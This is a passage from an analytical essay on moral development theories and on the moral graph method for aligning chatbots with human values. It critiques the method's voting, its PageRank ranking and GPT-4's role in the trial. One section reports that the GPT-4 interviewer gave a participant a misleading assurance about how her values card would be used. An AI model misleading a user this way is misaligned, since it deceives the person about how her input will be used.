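| Autonomy | An individual with needs, rights and preferences | Her father is in pain and wants her there | Appears early and stays fairly stable, while the reasons change |
| Community | A member of a family or other group, with duties to it | A daughter owes this to her parents | Rises from childhood into adulthood |
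| Divinity | A spiritual being with a soul to keep pure | Caring for parents is a sacred duty | Often low in childhood and rises in adolescence, but starts early where religion is part of daily life |

On Jensen's account, a person can keep using all three ethics and come to know each one better. In *Moral Development in a Global World* (2015), she argues that people start life with a shared moral inheritance and then develop in different directions that their cultures shape. Jensen and McKenzie note that young children in many cultures reason about harm to themselves and their own interests, which would explain why the first stages look so similar around the world.

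Pandya and Bhangaokar tested these predictions in *The development of moral reasoning in urban, high-social class families from Gujarat* (2024) by interviewing the same 72 young people in the Indian city of Vadodara twice, about four and a half years apart. They found that the use of Autonomy and Community increased. Divinity was prominent in middle childhood and then became less common. The younger children mostly worried that God would punish them, while adolescents who still used Divinity referred more to tradition and to God's authority.

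The change within Divinity looks much like Kohlberg's move from the preconventional to the conventional level. His lower stages may therefore describe how children develop within several moral outlooks, including religious ones. The decline of Divinity makes it harder to show that Indian moral development leads to a religious endpoint. But the participants came from prosperous urban families, and the oldest were only about sixteen at the second interview. *Moral reasoning among children in India* compared 144 richer and poorer children and found that the richer ones used Autonomy more, so children from poorer or rural families might show a different pattern.

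We also cannot tell whether people use an ethic well by counting how often they use it. A teenager who mentions God in every answer may be repeating a formula. Jensen's proposal describes several courses of development, but calling their endpoints mature requires a further argument, as it did for Kohlberg.

A culture can also have more than one endpoint. Jensen interviewed 80 adults aged 35 to 55 from orthodox and progressive groups in India and the United States. In both countries, the progressives used Autonomy more and the orthodox used Divinity more, although the American progressives were more inclined to extreme individualism than the Indian ones. Wainryb (2005), in *Moral Development in Culture*, criticises psychologists who describe whole continents as individualist or collectivist, arguing that people everywhere think in terms of both independence and interdependence. If she is right,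 the division that worries Kohlberg's critics also exists within American society.

### Conservatives answering as radicals

The political version of the criticism concerns the division between conventional and postconventional adults. Emler, Renwick and Malone (1983) suspected that this was mostly a difference between conservatives and liberals. They asked students to take the Defining Issues Test, in which people rate ready-made considerations, first as themselves and then as someone with different politics. Right-wing and moderate students scored higher when they answered as a radical than when they answered as themselves.

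According to the developmental explanation, conservatives score lower because they have not yet developed a more advanced way of thinking, but people cannot gain several years of development just because an experimenter asks them to. The students seemed to know which considerations a radical would choose but to find others more important when answering for themselves. Emler and his colleagues concluded that moral reasoning and political attitudes are largely the same thing.

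A defender can say that recognising what a radical would choose is easier than understanding why. A student playing the part could reject anything that sounds like law and order and pick from the remaining items. But this reply creates a problem for Rest's group, who had argued that people need the right ideas already in their minds to make sense of the test's higher items. If students can find those items by their political tone, the test partly measures whether people like that tone.

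Rest, Stephen Thoma and their colleagues answered mainly with other evidence. In *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies*, Narvaez, Getz and colleagues (1999) accept that higher scores go with liberal politics, and count 37 statistically significant associations, usually with correlations between 0.40 and 0.60. Politics and scores therefore usually share between 16 and 36 per cent of their variation, which is a lot but too little to show that the two are identical. They explain the link by saying that people who start to think postconventionally stop supporting authorities without question, and then find liberal positions more attractive.

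They also surveyed two churches of similar size in the same Minnesota neighbourhood, one liberal and one conservative. The 96 participants took the Defining Issues Test, answered questions about their religious beliefs and political identity, and gave their opinions on issues such as abortion, free speech and gay rights. Moral judgment, religion and politics together correlated at 0.79 with these opinions and predicted them better than any one alone. The result also held in a secular sample.

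This is a convincing answer to the claim that the test measures only politics, but a weak answer to the charge that it favours one side. The researchers chose two churches that were likely to disagree, which tends to make correlations larger. They measured opinions with the items that best separated a civil liberties group from a group that supported such liberties selectively. A test score that improves predictions of liberal opinions on these items could reflect moral development, or a part of liberalism that the one-question measure of political identity missed.

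Narvaez and colleagues name the philosophers Michael Sandel and Michael Walzer as right-wing examples to show that conservatives can count as postconventional too. The choice is odd, since Walzer edited the left-wing magazine *Dissent* for many years. A better case to consider would have been a conservative who defends inherited institutions because nobody can foresee what will happen without them. Outsiders can examine that reason, but the person who holds it may still rate the test's law-and-order items highly.

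Later findings are mixed. Markoulis (1989), in *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning*, repeated the role-playing idea with 75 politically active students and graduates in a different political culture, and interpreted the results as support for Emler. *Moral judgment, personality and attitude to authority* found that adolescents with higher scores were less conservative than those with lower scores, but the two groups did not differ in their attitudes to their parents, the police or the government. This fits poorly with the explanation that higher scorers become more liberal because they change their minds about authority, although the adolescents may have had good reasons to approve of these particular authorities.

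*The Development of Political Reasoning* observes that conservative, liberal and egalitarian attitudes correspond closely to Kohlberg's three upper stages. If he were right about those stages, egalitarians would be the most advanced thinkers. But the paper finds evidence only for "soft" stages, which do not meet the strict tests of a stage theory. A conservative would have good reason to ask whether a psychological test that ranks political outlooks in this order reflects the politics of the people who wrote it.

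### Relativism and several endpoints

Kohlberg's defenders have another reply, which many people find the most persuasive. They argue that if we reject every ranking of moral outlooks, we can no longer say that anyone learns anything about morality. We could say only that a country that abolishes slavery has changed its customs, and that a father who stops beating his children has changed his tastes.

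This is a strong objection to moral relativism, the view that no moral outlook is better than another except by the standards of some group, but it does not apply to the view that development has several mature endpoints. In music, for example, a violinist and a sitar player can each spend twenty years improving, and a good teacher in either tradition can tell a master from a beginner. Nobody has to decide whether the violinist is more advanced than the sitar player to recognize that some people play better than others.

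Some forms of relativism are also stronger than others. Edwards (1985) separates the scientific question of whether researchers can compare any part of morality across cultures from the philosophical question of what to conclude if they can. The evidence from Snarey and Gibbs suggests that researchers can compare at least the earlier forms of reasoning. Shweder's list of what any rational code must contain also rules out the idea that anything goes, since a rule that permits arbitrary harm fails by his standards wherever people follow it.

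Some values are harder to compare if moral development has several endpoints. The person in the Bible story who moves from scripture to independent judgment may gain by the standards of Autonomy and lose by those of Divinity. In the reversed story, a devout judge could call the move to scripture maturity without being confused or childish. That judge and a judge who favors Autonomy could still agree that a person who used to obey from fear and now obeys from love has grown. They wouldn't have to settle which tradition has the better ideal, because the change takes place within one of them.

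People who defend several endpoints still have to say who speaks for a tradition. Shweder has continued to defend cultural pluralism, and Heasman (2015), in *The cultural psychology of morality*, describes a lecture in which Shweder examined how pluralism conflicts with committed liberalism. But a Brahman householder and a widow who may not remarry might disagree about what Hindu morality requires. Wainryb, in *Moral lives across cultures*, emphasises that people argue about their culture's norms, resist them and sometimes change them. When the people burdened by a practice reject it on grounds accepted within their own tradition, outsiders who call it that culture's mature ideal have taken one side of a local argument.

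Researchers do not yet know how many endpoints of moral development there are, or whether the differences between them are fundamental. In *Morality*, a review of the field, Barrett (2026) concludes that psychologists still understand moral variation across cultures poorly and that whether moral universals exist remains an open question. Barrett adds that most leading theories come from European traditions, while everyday moral judgment in many places may be closer to an ethic of relationships and care. To find a different endpoint, researchers would have to ask people in those places whom they consider morally wise, and why, before showing them any theory's stages.

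## Taylor, Chang and the moral graph: comparing values without a ladder

Kohlberg, Kegan and Gilligan each described a mature way of thinking and ranked people by how close they came to it. The moral graph is meant to work without any such description. It relies only on judgments about whether a particular change of values made someone wiser, and its idea of such a change comes from the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang. If Taylor and Chang are right, people can have good reasons for preferring one value to another without any view about how human beings develop.

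### Judging the change itself

In *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argues that when the two sides of a moral dispute share no standard, we can often still judge the change from one view, X, to the other, Y. If we can give a convincing account of moving from X to Y as a gain in understanding, and no equally convincing account of moving from Y to X as a gain, we have a reason to prefer Y. Taylor is answering sceptics who assume that we must measure both views against a standard that both sides accept. Deep moral disputes often lack such a standard, so the sceptics conclude that reason cannot settle them.

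Sometimes the new view explains why the old one kept failing. Renaissance followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves unless something pushes it, and they searched in vain for whatever pushed a cannonball after it left the cannon. Galileo held that a moving object can keep going without a push, which explained both why the cannonball kept flying and why the search had failed.

In other cases, people discover that something they already accepted deserves more weight. Taylor's moral example is the change in Western attitudes to pain since the mid-eighteenth century, when crowds still watched executioners torture criminals to death. Those crowds knew pain was bad, but they also believed that a terrible crime upset the order of the universe and that a terrible punishment restored it. Once people had good reason to give up that belief, there was much less to outweigh the pain.

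Taylor thinks the most common kind of gain is simpler, because the change itself corrects a mistake. Pete, an eldest child, used to scream at his parents, look down on his younger siblings and feel cheated all the time. He then realised he had been half-consciously assuming that his family owed him more because he was the eldest. He had never endorsed that principle, and he rejected it as soon as he saw it clearly. Taylor says Pete can be confident that he has grown, because he changed by clearing up a confusion.

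Pete's case is the best evidence that judging one view wiser than another doesn't require a stage theory. Pete would be better off without his confusion even if nobody else shared it or gave it up at a certain age. Taylor also claims less than Kohlberg, who needed his highest stages to explain what the lower ones lacked. Taylor claims only that view Y is better than view X. A later view may improve on Y, and the claim implies nothing about people who hold neither X nor Y.

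Correcting a mistake also doesn't have to make someone more independent. Suppose the person in the Bible story noticed that they had never followed the Bible exactly, because they had been choosing which verses to obey. They could admit that they rely on their own judgment and try to use it well. They could also accept a church's guidance about which verses apply, so that they no longer choose by convenience. Both changes remove the same self-deception, and a judge could call either of them wiser.

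### Deciding what counts as a mistake

A critic can object that Taylor's test works only if we already know what counts as a mistake. Suppose Pete grew up in a farming community where the eldest child inherits the land and takes responsibility for the others. His belief that the family owed him something extra might have been correct, and a well-meaning social worker might have talked him out of it. Similarly, someone who considers obedience immature could describe any move away from it as clearing up a confusion, and the test would then rely on a theory of moral development after all.

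Taylor would reply that he means something narrower by a mistake, such as a contradiction, a confusion, or the neglect of a consideration whose importance the person cannot deny. The person also has to recognise the mistake. If Pete had put his belief into words and found that he agreed with it, Taylor's argument would have given him no reason to abandon it. So the test does depend on a prior view of what counts as a mistake, but that view applies to every outlook, and independent thinkers contradict themselves as easily as obedient ones do.

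This reply works well for contradictions but less well for neglected considerations, because people disagree about what is relevant. A liberal may think a believer has overlooked personal conscience, and the believer may think the liberal has overlooked God. Taylor requires that the person said to have overlooked a consideration be unable to deny its importance. This prevents either of them from winning just by asserting that something matters, but it also leaves some disputes unsettled. He admits that reasoning may not settle disputes between people from very different cultures, and says we have almost no understanding of what human sacrifice meant to the Aztecs.

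Taylor comes closer to a stage theory when he discusses people who cannot imagine any way of life but their own. He thinks they gain knowledge when they come to see their society as one among many, even if it makes them less happy. Kegan would say that their culture had moved from subject to object. But Taylor calls it a gain because other ways of life do exist, so these people now believe something true. A devout person can learn this without becoming less devout.

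Taylor also suggests that once people can imagine respecting every human being, whatever their role in society, they find the idea hard to reject. Defenders of women's subordination then have to offer special reasons for an exception, and many of these fail. Here Taylor does favour a direction of moral change similar to Kohlberg's. But this is a further claim about history and human nature, and we could reject it and still accept that Pete became wiser.

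### A value that joins other values

Taylor explains how a person can correct a value, but many people face two sound values that conflict. In *All Things Considered*, the American philosopher Ruth Chang (2004) asks how anyone can weigh considerations that seem to have nothing in common. In one of her examples, a philosophy department has one place left for a graduate student. Alyssa has more flair and originality, while Bertrand writes slightly more clearly. Most people would choose Alyssa, even though there is no set rule for how much clarity a given amount of flair is worth.

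Chang answers that flair, originality and clarity are all parts of what she calls a more comprehensive value, philosophical promise, which determines how much each of them counts. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to everyday morality. When honesty conflicts with tact, a person may discover that respect for the other person explains why both matter and when to put one first.

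Some comprehensive values have no name. Chang imagines two secretaries in 1950 who agree that one boss behaves worse than another. They are thinking of exploitation, condescension and lack of respect, but have no term for what connects these wrongs, because nobody yet speaks of sexual harassment. Chang argues in *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being* that the values which settle conflicts between morality and self-interest usually have no name either. We can judge that saving a drowning baby matters more than keeping an expensive pair of shoes dry, even if we cannot name the value that covers both.

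If values can be nameless, people might invent one whenever they need to justify a choice. Chang's test for a genuine comprehensive value is whether people can be wrong about how much weight each of its parts should get. A professor who chose graduate students almost entirely for their handwriting, for example, would have misunderstood philosophical promise. But if you had to choose the best of a corkscrew, an equation and a plate of sea urchin sushi, judging them by usefulness, mathematical beauty and taste, you could make up any formula and nobody could tell you that your weights were wrong.

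Chang admits that she cannot explain what holds a comprehensive value together. She compares such a value to the picture on a jigsaw puzzle and calls its unity a profound mystery, though she points out that familiar values such as beauty raise the same question. *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values* disputes her arguments, including her claim that only her approach deals adequately with the unity of values. This gap in her account matters in practice because people may disagree about what unites the same values. One person may think respect joins honesty and tact, while another thinks loyalty to the community does. They will then weigh honesty and tact differently, though neither needs a theory of development to do so.

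A comprehensive value also does not have to favour independence. A believer may regard obedience to God as the comprehensive value, and mercy and strictness as its parts, because obedience explains when to be merciful and when to be strict.

### What the designers mean by "wiser"

Klingefjord and colleagues combine the two accounts. They call value A wiser than value B in a context if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs to choose by B there. They take from Taylor the idea that A might clarify what was important about B, and from Chang the idea that A might balance B with other important values.

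Chang compares options, such as two students, in light of a value. She does not say that philosophical promise is wiser than clarity, and it would be odd to say so, since clarity is part of philosophical promise. Klingefjord and colleagues draw on her account but add that someone who has learned the broader value can stop choosing by the narrower one. This is plausible for honesty and respect, because a person who fully respects others will usually be honest with them. But some people keep a strict rule of honesty because they don't trust themselves to judge when respect permits a lie, and they still need the narrower value.

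Klingefjord and colleagues say their definition lets them treat moral learning as a series of steps that people can justify one at a time, without relying on Kant's categorical imperative or a rule to maximise pleasure. The definition doesn't require a ladder of moral development, but its wording allows one. They offer clarification and balance only as examples of why a person might no longer need the old value, so a participant who thinks people stop needing obedience when they grow up could apply the definition too.

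The designers want to exclude what they call a shift of focus, in which a person decides that something fundamentally different is important. In one scenario from their trial, a ten-year-old would not do his homework. Participants agreed that, when motivation was the problem, someone who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser, because both values aimed at something like a sense of achievement. Moving from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment would be a shift of focus. Both values are good, but participants had no further value that showed when to put each first, so they ranked neither above the other.

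Without this distinction, a moral graph would mostly record which values people like. But whether a change is a gain or a shift of focus depends on what the person wanted from the old value. The change in the Bible story may be a gain for someone who followed scripture out of love for other people. If the person cared about obedience itself, the change is a shift of focus, and a judge who applies the definition correctly should not call the new value wiser.

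### From a scenario to an arrow

The procedure has eight steps:

1. **Scenario.** The participant chooses a difficult question that someone might ask ChatGPT. The trial offered three: the Christian girl considering an abortion, the boy who refuses to do his homework, and a request to describe the weapons used by the rioters at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.
2. **Interview.** GPT-4 asks what ChatGPT should consider when it answers. To get past slogans and rules, it may ask about a choice the participant has made or a person they admire.
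3. **Values card.** GPT-4 turns the answers into a card, leaving out considerations that are merely means to an end. If you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, you need one that is open, but only a wish for somewhere intimate expresses a value.
4. **Merging.** GPT-4 compares the new card with similar existing ones. It should merge two cards only if people who followed either one would attend to exactly the same things. The participant then sees the existing card and says how well it represents them.
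5. **Transition story.** GPT-4 looks for pairs of cards in which one might be a wiser version of the other, and writes a story about someone who moves between them.
6. **Vote.** Each participant reads three stories, which the software selects for their similarity to the participant's own card, and says whether the person became wiser. The possible answers are yes, no and not sure.
7. **Arrow.** If most voters agree, the designers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context.
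8. **Ranking.** An algorithm called PageRank uses the arrows to score the values, and the highest-scoring values in each context win.

The Meaning Alignment Institute gives stricter rules for the seventh step in its first report on the trial. It drops an arrow if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way, or if the answers vary too much. It also lists a fourth possible answer, that the two values are unrelated or parallel. That answer would let a participant report a change of priorities. With only yes, no and not sure, "no" could mean either that the person became less wise or that only their priorities changed.

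Participants also never see most possible pairs of values. GPT-4 proposes the pairs and writes a reason for each change, and participants accept or reject each proposal. The designers can therefore claim that people recognised these gains, but not that people would have thought of them without help.

### What 500 Americans produced

The participants matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within 15 minutes. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97 per cent arrived at a values card and 95 per cent felt well represented by their card after merging. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

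People rarely disagreed about which way an arrow should point. Of the 71 possible arrows with enough votes to consider, the institute's first report dropped only two because of such disagreement. Republicans and Democrats sometimes submitted different values and then agreed that a third was wiser than either. They may have agreed because they recognised clarification and balance, or because they shared a belief that maturity means independence.

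Each arrow was also based on few votes. If all 500 people judged three stories each, they cast 1,500 votes, an average of at most 15 for each of the 100 arrows. An arrow with ten votes in favour and five against could reflect real agreement among Americans or an unusual group of voters.

The graph contained only one small cycle, a set of values whose arrows lead back to where they started. If people judge B wiser than A, C wiser than B, and A wiser than C, their judgments don't put the three values in order. Klingefjord and colleagues left this cycle's arrows out of the ranking and take the near-absence of cycles as a sign that the graph is coherent.

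This is weaker evidence of coherence than it sounds. Eighty-five values form 3,570 possible pairs, and 100 arrows connect fewer than 3 per cent of them. If we placed 100 arrows between the values at random, we would expect an average of only about 0.5 three-value cycles. The real graph groups related values together, which gives cycles more chances to form, so the result is still some evidence of coherence. The low level of disagreement about individual arrows is better evidence.

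The most relevant result is that 89 per cent of participants said their own value had ended up in a fair position. The designers had shown them their card between one that other people had judged wiser and one judged less wise. Many of these participants were accepting that someone else's value was wiser than their own, which is harder than approving of a change in a fictional character.

Klingefjord and colleagues also cite the 89 per cent figure as evidence that people endorse the winning value in their branch of the graph over their own. But according to their main account, the question was about neighbouring values, and the winning value may be several arrows away. People can also call a position fair because they think the vote was fair, even if they believe the voters were wrong. The institute expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike.

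### From arrows to a ranking

Google's founders developed PageRank to rank web pages by the links between them. Applied to values, it can be pictured as a person wandering through the graph. From each value, they follow an arrow to a wiser one 85 per cent of the time (a damping factor of 0.85, the usual setting) and jump to a random value the other 15 per cent. If no arrow leads away from a value, they always jump. A value's score is the share of time they spend there.

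Suppose people judged B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, but nobody compared A with C. Random jumps bring the wanderer to each of the three values equally often, so each gets the same basic share, which we can call *t*:

| Value | Where its score comes from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Random jumps only | *t* ≈ 0.18 |
| B | Random jumps, plus 0.85 of A's score | 1.85*t* ≈ 0.34 |
| C | Random jumps, plus 0.85 of B's score | 2.57*t* ≈ 0.47 |

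The three scores must add up to 1, so *t* is 1 divided by 5.42, or about 0.18. If we only counted arrows, B and C would tie with one each. PageRank puts C first because C also benefits from the judgment that B was wiser than A. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone to recommend the best person they know, then asking those people for their recommendations.

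The method places C far above A although nobody compared them. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes such judgments carry over from one pair to the next. They say the assumption seems to hold for at least one step and call for more research. It could fail if the two arrows rest on different reasons. For example, B may clarify what mattered in A, while C balances B with a concern that people who live by A do not share. Those people would then see the move from A to B as a gain, but the move from B to C as a shift of focus.

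PageRank also ranks values that have no arrow between them in either direction. Participants saw no gain in wisdom in moving between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, but each value still gets a score, and the scores will usually differ. Taylor's argument doesn't justify that comparison, because he compares two views only when a justified change leads from one to the other.

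The method can even reverse a judgment that people made. Suppose they judge B wiser than three other values, and both C and D wiser than B. With the same damping factor, B would win with a score of about 0.31, against 0.22 each for C and D, because B receives weight from three values but splits what it passes on between C and D. The designers could avoid this by choosing only from values that nothing has surpassed, but the example shows that a higher score doesn't always mean a wiser value.

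The votes therefore produce an overall order, which we could reasonably call a ladder within one context. It is not a developmental ladder, because it includes no theory of how people develop. Nobody has to hold A before B, or either before C, and someone who holds the lowest value in one context may hold the highest in another. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest training a model to prefer answers based on higher-ranked values. Such a model would favour C over A whether or not anyone believed in stages of development, so the difference may not matter much for an AI system.

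The order may also extend beyond its context. In the trial, participants also saw cards that other people had written for the other two scenarios, and they picked the values they considered wise to apply in their own. They chose 38.3 per cent of these cards and 38.2 per cent of the cards from their own scenario. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as evidence that values generalise to new situations, which is useful for an AI system that will be used in many of them. But if designers apply the same values widely, the rankings of those values may resemble the general order in a stage theory. The result is hard to interpret because the software had selected cards similar to the participant's own, which could explain why the two rates were so close.

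### Since the first trial

In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues extended the approach from chatbots to markets and political institutions. They argue that designers need "thick models of value", which specify the form values take and how they relate to each other, but not which values people should hold. They compare these models to a grammar, which limits how people can build sentences but not what they can talk about. A system that records only preferences can show that a society stopped accepting slavery, but it cannot distinguish this from a change of fashion.

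One of their proposals is to accept a new value only if it demonstrably improves on an old one. They say that theories such as Taylor's and Chang's let us judge the improvement from the perspective of the person who holds the value. This is the clearest statement of the case against needing a theory of moral development, because the person, not a psychologist, decides what counts as progress. The proposal would also help separate changes that people endorse from changes caused by pressure or manipulation.

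The moral graph only partly meets this standard. Pete knew what he used to believe and why he gave it up, but the voters were judging changes in other people, most of them imaginary. Klingefjord and colleagues consider it a strength that participants can assess moral reasoning they haven't lived through. That may be so, but someone judging another person's change has to supply more of the standard for judging it than Pete did. The participants who reviewed their own card's position came closer to judging from their own perspective, although finding that position fair is not the same as being glad to have changed.

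Edelman and colleagues restate the results from the 500 Americans without reporting a new trial, and list as an open question whether the method can work for larger and more diverse populations. The institute had planned a global run with 100 scenarios instead of three, and estimated this would cost $50,000 for participants and computing. Klingefjord and colleagues said in their 2024 paper that they were already fine-tuning a model on a new, larger graph. Nobody appears to have published results from that model, from a second trial, or from any trial outside the United States.

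## Where a ladder could enter the comparison of values

Taylor and Chang show that people can judge one value wiser than another without a theory of moral development, but not that the participants in the moral graph trial did so. Klingefjord and colleagues describe every step of the procedure without mentioning stages. They come closest when they speak loosely of growing up, calling the moral graph a map of the values people live by as they go through life and writing of a person who "graduated" from one value to another. The omission doesn't settle the matter, because at several steps a language model or a participant has to decide what counts as wiser, and either could use a ladder of stages to do it.

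### From comparing values to judging people

In August 2023, before the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* described a plainer way to compare values. Participants would decide whether one value was more comprehensive than another, so that ChatGPT could consider only the more comprehensive one. That question didn't involve anyone changing or growing, but in the trial, participants read about a person who had changed and judged whether the person had become wiser. The institute explained afterwards that it used this judgment as a proxy for agreement that the new value was more comprehensive.

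Klingefjord and colleagues made the change for practical reasons. People find the kind of comparison the researchers wanted difficult in the abstract, but participants managed it when they had a story to read. The researchers also thought that the word "wisdom" gives most people the right intuitions.

That may be true, but "wiser" also brings in ideas that the planned question left out. Someone asked whether respect is more comprehensive than honesty will think about those two values, while someone asked whether a person became wiser may think about the wise people they know, who are probably older and more independent than they used to be. "More comprehensive" also resembles stage theory, since a later stage is supposed to absorb the earlier one, but few participants would notice the resemblance, whereas everyone has some picture of a person growing up.

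### What the interviewer accepts as a value

Under its instructions, the chatbot that interviews participants can respond to a slogan or a rule by asking what the participant pays attention to when deciding that the rule is right, and what good thing the rule is there to enable. The Meaning Alignment Institute calls rules and slogans "ideological commitments" and treats those of both political sides alike, accepting neither "Every life is precious" nor "My body, my choice" as a final answer.

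The two sides may still lose different amounts in translation. Klingefjord and colleagues give an example for each, using criteria that real participants supplied:

| | Pro-choice participants | Participants who defer to religion |
|---|---|---|
| Rule or slogan | "Pro-choice" | Follow the word of the religious leader |
| Value in one or two words | Freedom, agency | Authority, tradition |
| What ChatGPT should look for | Ways to encourage the girl to make her own choice, and actions that affirm her autonomy | People with more wisdom and life experience who can help her get perspective, and chances to see her life through the eyes of someone older |

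The first column begins and ends with autonomy, while the second begins with authority and ends with perspective. In the second, a leader whose word settled the matter becomes an adviser whose advice the girl may or may not follow. A stage theorist could describe this change as progress from obedience to considering more points of view.

The designers can explain the difference without mentioning maturity. They want to know what a model should pay attention to, and a model given "follow the leader's word" would attend only to what the leader says. The translation is also often accurate, since many people who would send the girl to her pastor do want her to have someone wise to talk to.

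It fails when the participant has no further reason for the rule. The Meaning Alignment Institute concedes in a footnote that a rule doesn't always have a value behind it, and that the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to the participant. The designers' definition of a value doesn't require this substitution. They count as a value any criterion that a person uses in choosing and wants to uphold for its own sake, which can include obedience to God.

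The earlier plan also dealt with "bad values" such as white supremacy. The Meaning Alignment Institute said these were not values at all, and that the chatbot would keep asking questions until it found a relatable motive the participant endorsed, such as protecting one's community. The designers do favour some content here, but they favour it because other people can relate to it, not because it comes late in life.

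One part of their analysis conflicts with Kohlberg's theory. After the trial, Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how ideological each participant's first answer was, based on political slogans, attempts to persuade, and strong moral judgments about other people's lives. Kohlberg thought that a judgment is fully moral only if it applies to everyone in the same position, so he expected mature people to make judgments about other people's lives. The rating did not affect the graph, and participants with ideological first answers felt as well represented by their cards as everyone else. But the use of this rating suggests that the designers' dislike of moralising comes from a wish to avoid political conflict and has little to do with a theory of moral stages.

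Kegan's theory resembles the chatbot's interview more closely. To say what you pay attention to when you choose by a value, you have to step back from the value and look at it. People with this ability score higher on the Subject-Object Interview and will probably find the chatbot's questions easier. But few participants failed to reach a card, and the card doesn't record how well they did. Once GPT-4 has merged similar cards, a woman who has examined her loyalty to her church can end up sharing a card with one who never has. So voters can't be ranking the cards by order of mind, unless they take words such as "conscience" or "reflection" as signs of a later order.

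### A participant who grew towards scripture

The participant who called abortion murder also told a story, which Klingefjord and colleagues print in full. When the chatbot asked about a hard decision that her faith had guided, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant. She was already a Christian but would have had an abortion, because she was more concerned about herself. Since then, she said, she had "matured" in her faith and was no longer pro-choice. She remembered being scared and thought she hadn't considered the full outcome of what she was doing. Now she thinks about how other people would feel, and she looks to the Bible when she doesn't know what to do.

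She sees her move from private choice to scripture as growth, though a judge who equates maturity with independence would have to say that she went backwards. Some of the psychologists would disagree with that judge. Gilligan's first transition begins when a woman criticises her concern for her own survival as selfish, as this participant does. Kohlberg would probably see a move from self-interest to the expectations and laws of a community, which is a step up his scale. Kegan would want to know whether she had examined her church's teaching or simply absorbed it. So a stage theory, properly applied, would count at least part of the change as development, unlike the crude ladder, which treats religious obedience as a low stage whatever the reasons behind it.

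Most of her story is missing from her card, "Religious Adherence". The card lists situations in which religious beliefs guide decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them. It omits her concern for how others would feel, which she gave as the lesson of the episode. Anyone who later compared this card with one about conscience was comparing conscience with GPT-4's summary of her faith. If they found conscience wiser, the summary may have been part of the reason.

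The chatbot also misunderstood her. When she said she had matured in her faith, she meant that she was now on the right path, but the chatbot replied that she seemed to value the process of maturation and reflection and the changes in perspective it can bring. She answered that she now thinks of how others would feel, and in her next reply she named the Bible as her guide.

She accepted the card on the condition that ChatGPT use it only with Christians. She believed that other religions were false, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to keep their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card reflected her personal values and wouldn't guide conversations with all users. This was misleading, because the Meaning Alignment Institute hoped to build a single model for people of every ideology and culture, and the card asks ChatGPT to help "the user" adhere to whatever religious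 beliefs the user has. When she objected again, the chatbot asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT. She repeated that the card should be used only with fellow Christians, and the chatbot thanked her for submitting the value.

A chatbot that serves people of many religions may well have to set such a condition aside. But the participant was making a claim about what is true for everyone, and the chatbot turned it into a fact about what she personally values. A tolerant liberal would handle the disagreement the same way, and the response is also close to what Kohlberg looked for at Stage 5, where people with different values agree on terms for living together. We can't tell from the transcript which of these GPT-4 had learned, or whether it was only finishing the interview politely.

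This is only one conversation out of 500, and it may be unusual. The designers chose to print it because it began with the most ideological answer. But it shows that participants sometimes describe moral growth that ends in obedience, and that the procedure can lose such an account before anyone votes on it.

### GPT-4 chooses the direction

For each transition story, GPT-4 answers three questions that Klingefjord and colleagues set out:

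1. What meaningful thing are both values really about?
2. Now that the person has identified it, what has the person clarified about the old value?
3. How do the relevant items on the old card apply to the new value?

These three questions are the paper's criteria for an upgrade, and the full prompts are in the project's public code. The questions follow Taylor closely, and none of them mentions independence, age or maturity. But the first assumes that the two values share a purpose, and GPT-4 can nearly always produce one, because achievement, growth and connection are each broad enough to fit almost any pair. A shift of focus could then be mistaken for a clarification.

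GPT-4 also determines which value comes first in each story. A participant who thinks the order is wrong can answer no, but will see the opposite story only if GPT-4 has written that one too. This could turn a slight tendency in the model into a strong pattern in the graph. Suppose that, for ten pairs of values, most participants would accept a well-told story in either direction. If GPT-4 writes eight of the ten stories as moves towards independence, the graph will have eight arrows towards independence and two away from it, even though participants had no preference for either direction. Participants would also rarely disagree with one another, so the low level of disagreement in the trial is compatible with a ladder that came only from GPT-4.

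The example assumes very compliant voters, but the real ones found no gain in wisdom between igniting a child's curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. This shows that they could distinguish some mere changes of priority from improvements, but not how they would have voted on the reverse of the stories they accepted.

The first-person form may make a story harder to reject. The narrator used to believe one thing, found it wanting and now knows better. Readers learn of the events only from this narrator, who has already decided that the change was for the good. Pete, in Taylor's example, is in a similar position, but he has to live with his account, and that tests it. The narrator of a transition story exists only in the paragraph, so the account is never tested in this way.

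### The story about discipline

Klingefjord and colleagues show GPT-4's working for one story, which moves from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" in the case of the ten-year-old who won't do his homework. GPT-4 first wrote that discipline had really been about achievement and personal growth, then that curiosity can drive both more powerfully than discipline alone. It also went through the items on the discipline card, for example replacing strategies for instilling discipline with ways of guiding someone towards their passions.

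In the finished story, the narrator sticks to routines, follows role models and ends up exhausted. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy leads to hours of happy reading. The narrator reports that "there was no need for discipline or force" and concludes that curiosity can bring growth and achievement in a more enjoyable and sustainable way.

The story leaves out the boy. Participants were supposed to judge how ChatGPT should advise a parent, but the narrator talks about their own hobby. An adult who likes astronomy can read about it all night, but a child who likes computer games and dislikes fractions still has to learn fractions. The story also omits the word "alone". GPT-4's working left room for discipline as well as curiosity, while the narrator dismisses discipline altogether.

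According to the story, curiosity is also a better means to achievement. Participants could accept this claim about what works without a ladder, because of something they had read about motivation or seen in their own children. But the designers don't count a mere means as a value, and the story treats both discipline and curiosity as means. A parent who thinks self-command is part of a good character, whether or not it leads to achievement, would think the story had left out the point of discipline.

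### The published transitions on three ladders

The table uses the stages of Kohlberg, Kegan and Gilligan to code four transitions that the designers have described. The last column gives a reading in which each change only clarifies the old value.

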